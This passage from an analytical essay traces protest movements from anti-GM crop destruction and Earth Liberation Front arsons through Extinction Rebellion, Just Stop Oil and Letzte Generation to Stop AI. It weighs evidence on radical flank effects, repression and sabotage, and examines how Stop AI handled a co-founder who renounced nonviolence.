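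French activists show that openness can work on a larger scale. About 7,000 people registered with the Faucheurs volontaires ("volunteer reapers"), a campaign launched in 2003 with a charter of nonviolence. They destroyed crops using only their hands and feet, and at one field they gave the police a list of everyone involved. A farmers' union backed the campaign, which shared the costs of court cases and fines, so people who acted openly were less isolated than in Britain. The campaign also did much more damage, with activists destroying about half of France's field trials each year from 2004 to 2007.

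### The acquittal over Lyng

On 26 July 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists, including the organisation's British director, Lord Melchett, cut down part of a GM maize trial on William Brigham's farm at Lyng, Norfolk. They did it openly and waited to face the legal consequences. The following April, a jury acquitted them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of that charge in September 2000.

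According to The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal*, the activists relied on the Criminal Damage Act 1971, under which a person may have a "lawful excuse" for damaging property to protect other property. They argued that the maize threatened nearby crops. The president of the National Farmers' Union called the verdict "perverse", according to Farmers Weekly's *Farm leader's fury at GM trial verdict* (2000). A lawyer quoted in Farmers Weekly's *GM acquittal 'sets no precedent'* said another jury could decide differently.

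Earth First! Action Update's *Greenpeace Trial* (2000) notes that the defence depended on the activists' aim of removing the whole crop, since leaving most of the maize standing would hardly protect the neighbours. The law therefore gave a better excuse to someone who tried to destroy an entire field than to a genetiX snowball volunteer who stopped at 100 plants. The acquittal may have reassured activists that ordinary people would listen to them, but it weakened the case for keeping the damage small.

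The action also caused trouble among opponents of GM crops. Greenpeace had not consulted genetiX snowball, which had planned to target the same site, and some Greenpeace branches abroad thought that destroying crops compromised the organization's commitment to nonviolence.

### Regulation, supermarkets and the end of the trials

Opponents of GM crops won major concessions by lawful means. The large British supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand food in 1998 and 1999, and in June 1999 European governments began a moratorium on new commercial licences. These concessions did not quickly calm militants, who kept destroying crops when the British government started larger trials that year. By 2003, activists claimed to have destroyed or damaged 91 of the 476 trials, about one in five.

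Doherty and Hayes find no demonstrable effect of government accommodation on how often activists destroyed crops in either country. This makes sense, because the concessions dealt with what people bought and ate and gave nothing to activists who feared contamination from the trials, which still released pollen. The supermarkets' retreat may have helped keep tactics mild by showing that the campaign was winning, as happened when suppliers abandoned Huntingdon Life Sciences, but nobody has measured this.

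The raids became rarer once there were few crops left to destroy. In March 2004 the government was ready to license a GM maize made by Bayer, but the company, which had faced more than 50 protests over several months, decided not to apply. When researchers tried to restart trials in 2007 and 2008, activists destroyed crops again. Britain had grown no GM crops commercially, so it had little experience of its own to disprove the activists' fears.

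### The Rothamsted appeal

In 2012 Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute north of London, was testing wheat that its scientists had modified to repel aphids, so that farmers could spray less pesticide. A group called Take the Flour Back, acting openly as genetiX snowball had, gave about two months' notice that it would destroy the crop on 27 May.

The scientists used the time to write to the protesters. In the letter, reproduced in Science Media Centre's *UK scientists call on anti-GM group to reconsider threats*, they wrote, "we know we cannot stop you from taking the action you plan", and said they did not want anyone to use force against the protesters. They also released a video asking people to leave their work alone. In its reply, published in GMWatch's *Open letter to Rothamsted* (2012), Take the Flour Back thanked the scientists and proposed a public debate with a neutral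 chair.

The appeal won the scientists a lot of sympathy because it showed the public a few worried researchers instead of a corporation. But Farmers Weekly's *GM wheat field trial fails to deter aphids* reports that they also had a court order, a 2.7-metre fence, round-the-clock guards and up to 500 police officers. The group did not reach the crop, although one man climbed the fence and pulled up some of it. Security cost about £1.8 million, compared with £732,000 for the research. The wheat probably survived more because of the fence and the police than because of the appeal.

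The wheat then failed to deter aphids in the field. If the protesters had waited, they would have learned this without giving their opponents an attacked experiment to defend.

Both sides could make their case because the protesters had announced a date. Nobody could have written such a letter to a group that planned to come secretly at night.

### Two fires at universities

In the United States, some opponents of biotechnology turned to arson under the name Earth Liberation Front, which anyone could use. On 31 December 1999 they set fire to Agriculture Hall at Michigan State University, causing about $1 million in damage. They targeted the office of a programme that developed GM crops for poor countries, with funding largely from the American government's aid agency. Many people with no connection to the programme also worked in the building.

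On 21 May 2001, members of the network known as the Family burned the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture, which cost about $7 million to rebuild. They wanted to stop Toby Bradshaw, who they believed was genetically engineering poplars. Bradshaw studied poplar genetics, but he bred his hybrids by ordinary crossing. The fire destroyed other researchers' work on endangered plants and wetland restoration, which the arsonists would presumably have supported. The same night, others in the network burned buildings and vehicles at an Oregon poplar farm, where the trees were also conventional hybrids.

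The fires did not noticeably slow the spread of GM crops, which American farmers planted on more land each year. But the fires gave people a reason to associate opposition to biotechnology with arson at universities. In 2009 a judge sentenced Marie Mason to nearly 22 years in prison for the Michigan State fire and other attacks. Her former husband, who had helped her set the fire, had become an informant.

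Secrecy made the mistakes more likely, because the arsonists could not ask Bradshaw or the farm's owner what they were growing. According to an early issue of Earth First! Action Update, when genetiX snowball planned its second action, for July 1998, the activists found out that the farmer had already stopped growing GM crops because he too distrusted them.

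## Climate protest with a deadline: Extinction Rebellion, Just Stop Oil and after

Climate activists later took up this kind of open lawbreaking on a much larger scale, while telling people that time had almost run out. Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018, and its founders saw it as an emergency response. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *Extinction Rebellion Insights from the Inside*, writes that societies are heading for collapse and that humans could even make themselves extinct. He argues that a government driving your family over a cliff is no longer legitimate, and that people have a duty to rebel against it. But he insists that they rebel without violence, because hurting people is wrong and because he thinks nonviolence has often worked better. Many thousands of people accepted some version of this argument, and hardly any of them attacked anyone.

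### Rules, roles and arrest

Extinction Rebellion UK's *Our Principles and Values* lets anyone who follows its ten principles act in the group's name. The Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front offered their names to strangers on similar terms, and people committed arson under those names. Extinction Rebellion shows that a name anyone can use does not have to lead to arson, and that the rules attached to it matter more. One of its principles is nonviolence. Another is to avoid blaming and shaming, since everybody lives in a toxic system and "no one individual is to blame". Someone who believes this has little reason to attack an oil executive's home.

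The group also aims to mobilise 3.5% of the population, a threshold based on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on past campaigns. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, and violence would put most of them off.

Extinction Rebellion gives tactical, strategic and ethical reasons for nonviolence, and says members need not be pacifists if they behave nonviolently during its actions. Giving several reasons is sensible, because a member who stops believing one still has the others. But the group says it can stand in solidarity with people elsewhere who use force "in self-defence and out of necessity", and someone convinced that oil companies are killing her could use the same excuse. Extinction Rebellion US's "strict, non-negotiable commitment to nonviolence" leaves less room for that excuse.

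Members did not have to risk arrest, and Extinction Rebellion UK tells newcomers that they can hold banners, act as stewards or design leaflets. Those willing to risk arrest usually trained in nonviolence and joined an affinity group, as protesters had at Seabrook, and volunteers waited outside police stations to meet them on release. *The Arrestables*, in the London Review of Books, describes a dismayed young officer arresting a woman in her eighties at a roundabout in Dover while other protesters applaud. People who felt they had to make a sacrifice could make one alongside others, with their friends' approval and without hurting anybody.

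Extinction Rebellion's open structure still let small groups do things that most members opposed. In a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse, a few activists climbed onto rush-hour trains in east London in October 2019, and angry commuters dragged them off. Most members polled beforehand had opposed the action, but nobody in the group had the power to forbid it.

Just Stop Oil began in February 2022 as a smaller, more disruptive offshoot of Extinction Rebellion, demanding that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. According to the encyclopedia article *Just Stop Oil*, activists worked in autonomous blocs that shared resources but had no formal leaders. They blocked roads, interrupted sports matches and threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Their idea of nonviolence evidently allowed property damage, since openDemocracy reported that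 they also destroyed several petrol pumps on the M25, the motorway around London.

Germany's Letzte Generation ("Last Generation") took its name from a 2021 hunger strike in Berlin and became known for gluing its members to roads. It had well-known spokespeople and a small core team that decided strategy. For *Organisational forms in the climate justice movement*, Monninger (2025) interviewed people from four German climate groups and describes how they had to trade speed against deliberation, and effectiveness against participation. A core team can call off a dangerous action within hours, which Extinction Rebellion could not do in east London. But members may feel betrayed, as the Clamshell Alliance's members did when its committee cancelled an occupation.

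### After the deadline

Extinction Rebellion shifted from disruption towards large, lawful gatherings. Its "Big One" march in April 2023 attracted at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Yet Just Stop Oil got more press coverage that month, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026). Leaders who want frightened members to choose lawful marches have to compete with the publicity that disruption attracts.

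On 27 March 2025, Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its direct action the following month. A ban on new oil and gas licences was now government policy, and in a statement printed in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history. But it also predicted "billions being killed, mass civil unrest and social collapse" in a passage quoted in AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?* (2025), and said it was working on a new strategy. The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped* also mentions thousands of arrests and a state crackdown on protest, so victory was probably not the only reason the group stopped.

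Letzte Generation gave up roadblocks at the start of 2024. Berlin police had counted 550 of its protests in the previous year, and prosecutors there had opened 3,700 proceedings over two years, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s Last Generation climate activists announce strategy change, ditch roadblock protests*. The group later dropped its name, which referred to the last generation before the climate's tipping points. Its co-founder Carla Hinrichs said in an interview, "Today, we can no longer be sure that this is true" (Clean Energy Wire, *German Last Generation climate activist group drops name*).

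In early 2025 the group split in two. The Ecologist's *After the 'Last Generation'* links one successor, the Widerstands-Kollektiv ("resistance collective"), to unofficial bike lanes and deflated SUV tyres. The other, Neue Generation, announced an attempted revolution outside the German parliament in April 2026, which the Berlin newspaper taz found harmless. The Austrian branch had already disbanded. Its members wrote that "society has failed" in a letter quoted in Clean Energy Wire's *No prospects for success*.

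All these people had decided that the deadline might have passed or that they had lost, and they responded by painting bike lanes, planning another campaign or going home. Believing it is too late evidently does not lead to violence by itself. The American record suggests the same. Zhang (2026), in a review of Thomas Zeitzoff's book *No Option But Sabotage*, asks why secret sabotage declined in the United States just as climate change became more visible and urgent. Zeitzoff answers that tactics depend on subcultures, recruitment networks and repression, as well as on how bad things look. But climate change gets worse gradually, so there is nearly always something left to save after a deadline passes. That makes it easier to carry on peacefully than it would be for someone expecting a single catastrophe.

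### Do disruptive groups help the moderates?

Activists who want to escalate often say that extremists make moderates look reasonable. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the second, participants first read about a made-up climate group. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, others that its activists damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers also varied how radical the group's aims were. Everyone then read the same description of a peaceful group and rated their support for it out of 100. Support averaged 73.2 among those who had read about the radical tactics and 69.3 among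 the rest. Radical aims made no difference. The effect of radical tactics was about the same size in the first experiment, which was on animal rights.

This is good evidence for a small effect, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made them more likely to contrast the two, as Simpson and colleagues concede. People also liked the group much less when it threw stones than when it was peaceful.

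Ostarek, Simpson, Ozden and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, tested whether a real protest by a radical group increased support for a moderate one. They knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would disrupt the M25 for a week in November 2022, so they surveyed a sample of British adults just before the protest and surveyed 1,415 of them again just after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

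The survey had no control group, so it could not fully separate the effect of the protests from that of a UN climate conference held at the same time. The link with awareness partly reduces this problem, but 87% of people had heard of Just Stop Oil before the week began, so the result depends on modest changes in how familiar people said they were with it. Support for climate policies did not rise with awareness. The relationship was slightly negative, but not statistically significant. Ozden and others had also run three surveys of about 2,000 people each around the group's blockades of oil depots that April, and found no loss of support for climate policies.

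Other experiments are less encouraging. In three experiments reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause itself. Two of these researchers also worked on the study that found a benefit for moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got different results in two experiments. A radical flank raised support for moderates in a British sample of 485 people, but in an American sample of 455 it only lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest reduced support for the activists but not for the wider movement.

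The studies measure support for different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Groups that use extreme tactics generally become less popular, while their moderate allies gain a little support or none. The studies disagree mainly about support for the cause itself, which falls in some and doesn't change in others.

Just Stop Oil fits this pattern. Berglund and colleagues found that only 16% of the British public viewed it favourably in 2023, while 82% still thought climate change important. In a separate, unrepresentative survey, 17 of 250 people could describe the group's demand reasonably well. Support for banning new oil and gas licences fell that summer and later recovered. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security rather than to the protests. That is plausible, but a minister was also calling the opposition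 Labour Party the political wing of Just Stop Oil, so the protests gave the government material for its arguments.

Any benefit may also be brief. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026), Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They tested whether coverage of Letzte Generation changed attitudes to Fridays for Future, the milder school-strike movement. For every ten extra articles about Letzte Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. They found no gain over longer periods. At left-leaning outlets, coverage of Letzte Generation also helped Fridays for Future less than the same amount of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.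 People who comment on news sites are unusual, but the split makes sense because the protests pleased sympathisers and annoyed everyone else.

None of this research examined firebombings or killings. A gain of four points out of a hundred for another organisation, lasting perhaps a month, is a weak reason to block a road, and it doesn't justify setting fire to anything.

### Malm's case for sabotage

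Andreas Malm, who teaches human ecology at Lund University in Sweden, has made the best-known argument for escalating to sabotage. In *The moral case for destroying fossil fuel infrastructure*, Malm (2021) compares oil and gas installations to an incendiary device in a block of flats where people are already dying in the cellars, and argues that the residents would be entitled, perhaps obliged, to disable it. He sees no such case for hurting people. In his book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, from the same year, he adds that the suffragettes and other successful movements had militants who destroyed property, and that sabotage could deter investors from new fossil fuel projects.

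The comparison is persuasive because disabling the device saves the residents. Destroying one pipeline saves nobody if the owner repairs it or another company sells more oil. Sabotage would have to be widespread and last for years to affect the climate, and Malm does want a mass movement. He has pointed to France, where crowds have tried to dismantle an agricultural reservoir. That example might justify joining such a crowd, but it does little to justify acting alone.

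Sabotage also has political drawbacks. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Gunderson and Charles, who concluded from earlier research that property destruction reduces support for climate policy and makes repression easier. The rule against hurting people works only if each saboteur judges the risks well, and someone who cuts off a city's electricity can harm a patient on a ventilator without ever seeing her.

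Few climate activists have taken Malm's advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls sabotage an unpopular tactic in the movement, and the magazine Prospect, discussing Zeitzoff's book, says environmentalists aren't driving the rise in political violence.

### Shut the System and the Berlin blackouts

A few people did go underground. In February 2024, Extinction Rebellion supporters dressed as cleaners protested outside insurance companies in London, and police took some of them away in vans. At night, hooded members of a new group, Shut the System, sprayed three insurers' offices with red paint and ran off before the police came, according to ZNetwork's *Sabotage Is on the Menu*. Shut the System promised in its manifesto to carry out escalating sabotage of "tools, property and machinery" until companies stopped supporting fossil fuel expansion, as quoted in Mother Jones' *As Europe Criminalizes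 Environmental Protest, Some Activists Turn to Sabotage*.

In January 2025 the group claimed to have damaged internet cables outside insurers' offices in four cities. Police arrested a 29-year-old man (Recamara, 2025, *London police arrests man over alleged sabotage outside insurers' offices*). That August the group claimed further attacks at JP Morgan Chase and Allianz, which police were investigating (The Guardian, 2025, *Police investigate sabotage claims by UK activists against ‘fossil fuel finance’*). The targets it names are property, and its stated grievance is fossil fuel finance, not AI. But when a group promises to escalate until the other side gives in, the only limit it sets is on its choice of targets.

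Saboteurs in Berlin have done far more harm. In September 2025 an arson attack on the power network cut off tens of thousands of households in the south-east of the city. In an anonymous letter, people claiming responsibility said they had targeted a technology park and the companies there. On 3 January 2026 another attack cut power in the south-west, and it did not fully return until 7 January. The Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group"), a left-wing militant group, claimed responsibility.

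Computer Weekly reports that the January claim cites AI, and BeBeez's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026) reports that it cites data centres. The group's complaint is about technology's demand for energy and the resulting damage, which is very different from a fear that AI will kill everyone. The group's name also predates the current argument over AI. People using it have claimed sabotage since 2011, first against railways and later against power lines and a Tesla factory's electricity supply. By early 2026 police had not identified any of them.

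Other attackers have objected to technology for different reasons. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research institute in The Hague, describes incendiary attacks in April 2026 on a research centre under construction in Pisa and on electrical facilities supplying arms factories in France. Anarchists claimed both as protests against the use of technology in war. The same week, someone fired shots at a city councillor's home in Indianapolis, reportedly over a planned data centre. Counting these attacks as one wave of anti-AI violence would exaggerate how much of it comes from people worried about extinction.

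### When punishment deters and when it backfires

Shut the System said in a statement quoted in the Morning Star that "we have been forced underground by draconian anti-protest laws". In *Why Climate Activists Are Slashing JP Morgan's Electricity Cables* (Hames, 2025), a member gave much the same reason for the group's secrecy, saying that "open organising is impossible".

British penalties for disruptive protest had become severe, though saboteurs also have a motive to blame someone else for their actions. Drilled, a climate news outlet, describes the policing law that Parliament passed in 2022 as an explicit reaction to disruptive climate protest. In July 2024 a judge jailed five Just Stop Oil activists for four to five years for conspiring to cause a public nuisance. They had helped plan, partly on a video call, the M25 protests that Ostarek and colleagues studied. In March 2025, appeal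 judges cut about six years from the 41 years that these five and other climate activists had received in total, according to a Morning Star headline.

Prosecutors in other countries have also pursued serious cases against climate activists. In May 2023 German police raided members of Letzte Generation on suspicion of financing a criminal organisation. DW's *Germany* (2023) reports that the group was still collecting money and calling for protests the next day. A court in Flensburg has since decided that the group was not a criminal organisation. In Spain, prosecutors sought five-year terms for 11 Greenpeace activists who went on trial in Valencia in 2026 over a protest that Greenpeace International's *11 Greenpeace activists face unprecedented 5-year punishment in Spain* calls peaceful.

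Political scientists have long disagreed about whether repression reduces dissent. Mark Lichbach argued in 1987 that it often changes the kind of dissent instead, with people turning to violence when a state punishes peaceful protest and to peaceful protest when it punishes violence. In 1998 Will Moore found support for this in records of conflict in Peru and Sri Lanka. In 2009 Gary LaFree and colleagues examined six British measures against violence in Northern Ireland and found more signs of backlash than of deterrence, although attacks fell after a very large deployment of troops in 1972. Both studies covered armed conflicts, so they are only a rough guide to how climate protesters will respond to repression.

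Lichbach's argument applies easily to Britain, because a protester who sits in a road and waits for the police is almost certain to be caught. If she expects four years in prison, a saboteur with a one in ten chance of arrest would have to expect a forty-year sentence to face the same average penalty. People don't calculate this precisely, but they can see that acting openly now carries a heavy penalty. Mass arrests of people who invaded laboratories in daylight had a similar effect on the British animal liberation movement.

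Still, most people did not switch to secret sabotage. Shut the System seems to be small, and it appeared after the new laws but before the longest sentences. Far more Just Stop Oil supporters stopped breaking the law. Letzte Generation's members faced thousands of proceedings without taking up arson. Punishment probably deterred many people while pushing a few into secrecy. Even so, the overall outcome can be worse, because a few secret saboteurs can do more damage than hundreds of people sitting in a road, and nobody can talk to them before they act.

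Palestine Action, which sabotaged arms companies, is a possible example from outside the climate movement. Britain banned the group as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. Recorded Future, a security company, judged in *Palestine Action* (2025) that the group's global network had very likely become more active afterwards. But much of that network is in other countries, where the ban has no force, so this is weak evidence about whether the ban deterred people in Britain.

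Harsh sentences also make it harder for people inside a movement to argue for restraint. In a 2006 case about anti-war protesters, the British judge Lord Hoffmann described an informal bargain. Protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, and in return the police and courts act with restraint and take their motives into account. Extinction Rebellion's organisers could cite this bargain to impatient members, since people who protested openly faced a fine or a short sentence and had a chance to explain themselves in court. An organiser whose friend is serving four years for planning a roadblock will find that argument much harder to make.

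The public's view is less settled than ministers have suggested. In a 2023 survey that the polling company YouGov ran for Berglund and colleagues, 29% thought prison was the right punishment for nonviolent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road. But when YouGov asked in 2024 about the sentences given to Just Stop Oil protesters, a majority approved.

Punishment seems most likely to help when the worst tactics clearly carry the heaviest penalties and people can still protest openly without risking harsh sentences. Operation Backfire probably deterred arson because it targeted arsonists. Governments have good reason to jail people who black out a city in January, but giving similar sentences to people who sit down in front of traffic removes one of the best reasons a frightened activist has to choose a roadblock over sabotage.

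## Stop AI and the co-founder who gave up on nonviolence

Stop AI, which borrowed its open lawbreaking from Extinction Rebellion, grew out of PauseAI's Discord server, a public chat forum. Sam Kirchner and several others met there and found PauseAI far too polite. In February 2024, PauseAI US still held a joint protest with Kirchner, then campaigning under the name No AGI, outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. But he and Guido Reichstadter wanted to chain themselves to the doors. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) reproduces a later statement in which PauseAI US said the two founded Stop AI because it refused to go along with this.

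### Two sets of rules

PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law, bars disruption and, according to The Atlantic, counts property damage as violence. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the magazine that its protesters stand in one place and perhaps deliver a message, without blocking the street or keeping anyone from work. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that violence works against the group's aims but adds that, "more to the point", it is morally wrong. The moral argument gives volunteers a reason to stay peaceful even if they stop believing that peaceful protest will succeed.

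The weakness of this design is that standing in one place may not satisfy someone who expects to die soon. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, had attended a small, brief PauseAI protest and left frustrated. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the way to put pressure on a company is to come every day and be annoying.

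Stop AI took its tactics from Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book whose list includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. In the autumn of 2024, Stop AI members blocked the road outside OpenAI once and the entrance twice. On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors, then sat down with others to wait for the police. The offices were closed that Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

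Part of Stop AI's case for nonviolence was strategic. Its website, as UnHerd quotes it, claimed that "non-violent movements can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. At one point the group had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser who had taught computer science for more than 40 years, told reporters that she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Promising quick results was risky because anyone who believed both the promise and that timeline had good reason to lose patience by the second year.

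### Murder as a figure of speech

Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the group's longtime critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, notes that Stop AI claimed to forbid even jokes about violence. Yet in September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated developers of human-level AI with the caution their recklessness deserved, "many would have a bullet put through their head". There is no sign that Stop AI disciplined him, and it is hard to see who in such a tiny group would have disciplined one of its founders.

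The group also described its blockades as an attempt to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". Kirchner said on a podcast that October that he was willing to die for the cause, and that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with attempting to murder eight billion people. Calling for a prosecution is an appeal to the law, and Weiss-Blatt is a hostile reader who picked the worst quotations. Still, a member who took "murder" literally would have needed a reason to limit himself to blockades.

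### A founder under strain

Kirchner was 27, a former electrical technician who had moved from Seattle to start the group and had spent four months in a homeless shelter. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, later wrote that Kirchner had "panicked often" for months, and that after a few organisers spoke to him sternly, people agreed he should leave his position of influence. A fellow activist sometimes told him to tone it down and take a breath. As a young woman, she had become deeply depressed when people ignored her protests against nuclear weapons. Kaufmyn told UnHerd that she could see Kirchner was depressed and wanted to help, "but he was always very guarded".

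By then he had also lost his Stop AI co-founder, Reichstadter, who left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. Stop AI later said the group had removed him. Reichstadter then held a hunger strike and protested on his own. That December, police arrested him again outside OpenAI for allegedly defying a court order to stay away.

On 28 October, Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and had joined only that year. Hall wanted to talk less about everybody dying. He told a student newspaper that he felt obliged to warn people but thought that when they get too scared "they just kind of shut down". Six days after the election, an investigator working for the group's legal defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify at the activists' trial, which made national news. Stop AI was getting more attention than ever,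 whereas militants in other movements often gave up on peaceful protest when it seemed to be failing.

### The week of 16 November

That Sunday the organisers met to plan a demonstration, and Kirchner fell out with them over the wording of its message. He left, saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* also mentions disputes over money and control of the group's social media.

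Hall says that Kirchner confronted him in the evening and demanded access to Stop AI's funds, then punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see this but went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined Hall for concussion. Hall later showed a reporter his discharge form. Kirchner has not given his side, and no court has ruled on the allegation. City Journal reported that Kirchner wanted the money to buy a weapon. Stop AI said only that his behaviour had made Hall fear he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies.

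Hall told The Atlantic that on Monday Kirchner was apologetic but seemed torn. Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members of Stop AI called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what he might do. Hall and Kaufmyn said nothing came of the call. The group expelled Kirchner, who agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Ellen wrote that the organisers checked in with him every day. They were last in contact on Thursday evening.

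Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due at a press conference outside the courthouse at 8 a.m. with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter, before a hearing on their blockades. He didn't turn up, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Hall found Kirchner's apartment door ajar. He told KALW (2026), a San Francisco radio station, that Kirchner's phone and laptop were on the bed, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone. Members called the police again and warned the big AI companies.

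Just before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, and to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. A senior member of its security team told them there was no sign of "active threat activity". The next day, Stop AI published a statement naming Kirchner and disavowing his actions.

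### What nobody has established

It is unclear whether Kirchner ever threatened OpenAI. In early December the San Francisco Standard reported that callers had told the police that Friday that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". The police warned that he could be armed. But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and that as of Thursday it had not believed he had a weapon or the means to get one. The Atlantic attributes a series of emergency calls to Kirchner's own colleagues, so their fear of what he might do could have turned into a threat as people repeated it. Or a caller may have heard something the organisers had not. Nobody has linked Kirchner to an attack on anyone at an AI company.

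The two main newspaper and magazine accounts differ mostly in how they interpret Kirchner. The Atlantic, writing within about two weeks, relied on friends who described him as frightened and suspected he had gone camping. The Wall Street Journal, in a July 2026 article excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), linked him to a larger hard-line movement, along with the attack on Altman's home and the shooting at a councillor's house in Indianapolis. The friends had reasons to portray him and themselves favourably. Even so, The Atlantic's version fits the known facts better, because the Indianapolis gunman left a note about data centres, whereas Kirchner is not known to have attacked anyone outside his own group.

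The accounts also differ on the warnings to the police. The Atlantic describes calls on two days, the first of them fruitless. Kahan's (2026) Hebrew article for the news site ynet, *Leader in the AI resistance movement disappears and activists prepare for war*, summarises the Journal's story and describes only one warning, which led straight to the lockdown. That version makes the system sound more responsive than it was.

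Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, eight months after he disappeared. He faces the old trespassing charges and a warrant for failing to appear in court, but prosecutors do not appear to have charged him over the alleged assault or threats.

### What held

Hall's refusal to hand over the money was the simplest internal check and possibly the most useful. If Kirchner did want a weapon, the refusal denied him the means, and if he didn't, it did Kirchner little harm. But Hall seems to have had to refuse alone, and he says he was hit in the head several times for it. A rule that two people must approve every payment would have been better, because Hall could then truthfully have said he couldn't hand over the money by himself.

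The expulsion was also right. A group that promises nonviolence can't keep a member who has allegedly beaten its leader and says he has given up on nonviolence. Expulsion can backfire, as it did with Combat 18, but Stop AI reduced that risk by staying in touch with Kirchner afterwards. He had no faction to join because he was alone, but that also left him with nobody once he stopped answering.

Members of Stop AI also warned people, though they had strong reasons to keep quiet about a friend because they distrusted the police and were awaiting trial themselves. They reported their co-founder within about a day of the alleged assault, and on the Friday they warned the AI companies, which they were trying to shut down. By contrast, the anti-nuclear groups at Lemóniz never managed even to criticize ETA jointly in public.

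Their warning hurt the group. Members told SFGATE that they lost the Altman subpoena because Kirchner missed the hearing, although KQED reported that the judge had left the question to the trial judge. Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the hills and alleys of the Bay Area for Kirchner, whom he accused of punching him. He feared that Kirchner would hurt somebody or come to harm himself.

### What failed

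The first call to the police had no result. Officers may have had little to act on, since Stop AI itself did not think Kirchner was an immediate danger. The group had no other plan ready, and for four days a few organisers with no obvious training handled a possible mental health crisis in private. None of the published accounts mentions a doctor, a counsellor or a crisis team.

It is harder to say whether Stop AI should have told the companies on Monday. An early warning would have given OpenAI's guards more time, but it could also have brought police to the door of a man who was apologising and still talking to his friends. Given what the organisers knew, waiting would have been defensible if somebody qualified had been seeing him in the meantime, but nobody was, and that was the mistake.

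Kirchner also had a bad week ahead even if nobody had called the police. He had lost his place in the group he co-founded and had agreed to admit publicly to what he had done. On Friday he was due to speak for the cause on the courthouse steps with his co-defendants. Nobody knows why he left, but postponing the press conference would have done little harm and given him less to face at once.

Elmore had earlier thrown Kirchner out of PauseAI over tactics, which narrowed his choices. Nothing suggests that he was in distress then, and a group that obeys the law could hardly keep people who were determined to break it. But such exclusions gathered the most impatient activists in one small organisation, where fewer calm people could argue with them. When Stop AI in turn chose a milder message, its most frightened member became an outsider again. Hall thought the change had made Kirchner feel "betrayed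 and scared". The weeks after a group becomes more moderate are therefore a time to watch those who opposed the change, though this is no reason for a group to stay apocalyptic for the sake of one member.

Stop AI had a way to replace a leader but apparently no plan for what the old leader would do next. According to Ellen, Kirchner himself insisted that members should be able to vote people in and out. But he had moved to another city for this work, several members had once shared a house in West Oakland, and his friends were also his co-defendants. If he stopped being an organiser, he stood to lose his purpose and most of his social life. A leave of absence with a return date, or a smaller role that didn't put him in charge, might have let him rest without feeling that he was abandoning his sister.

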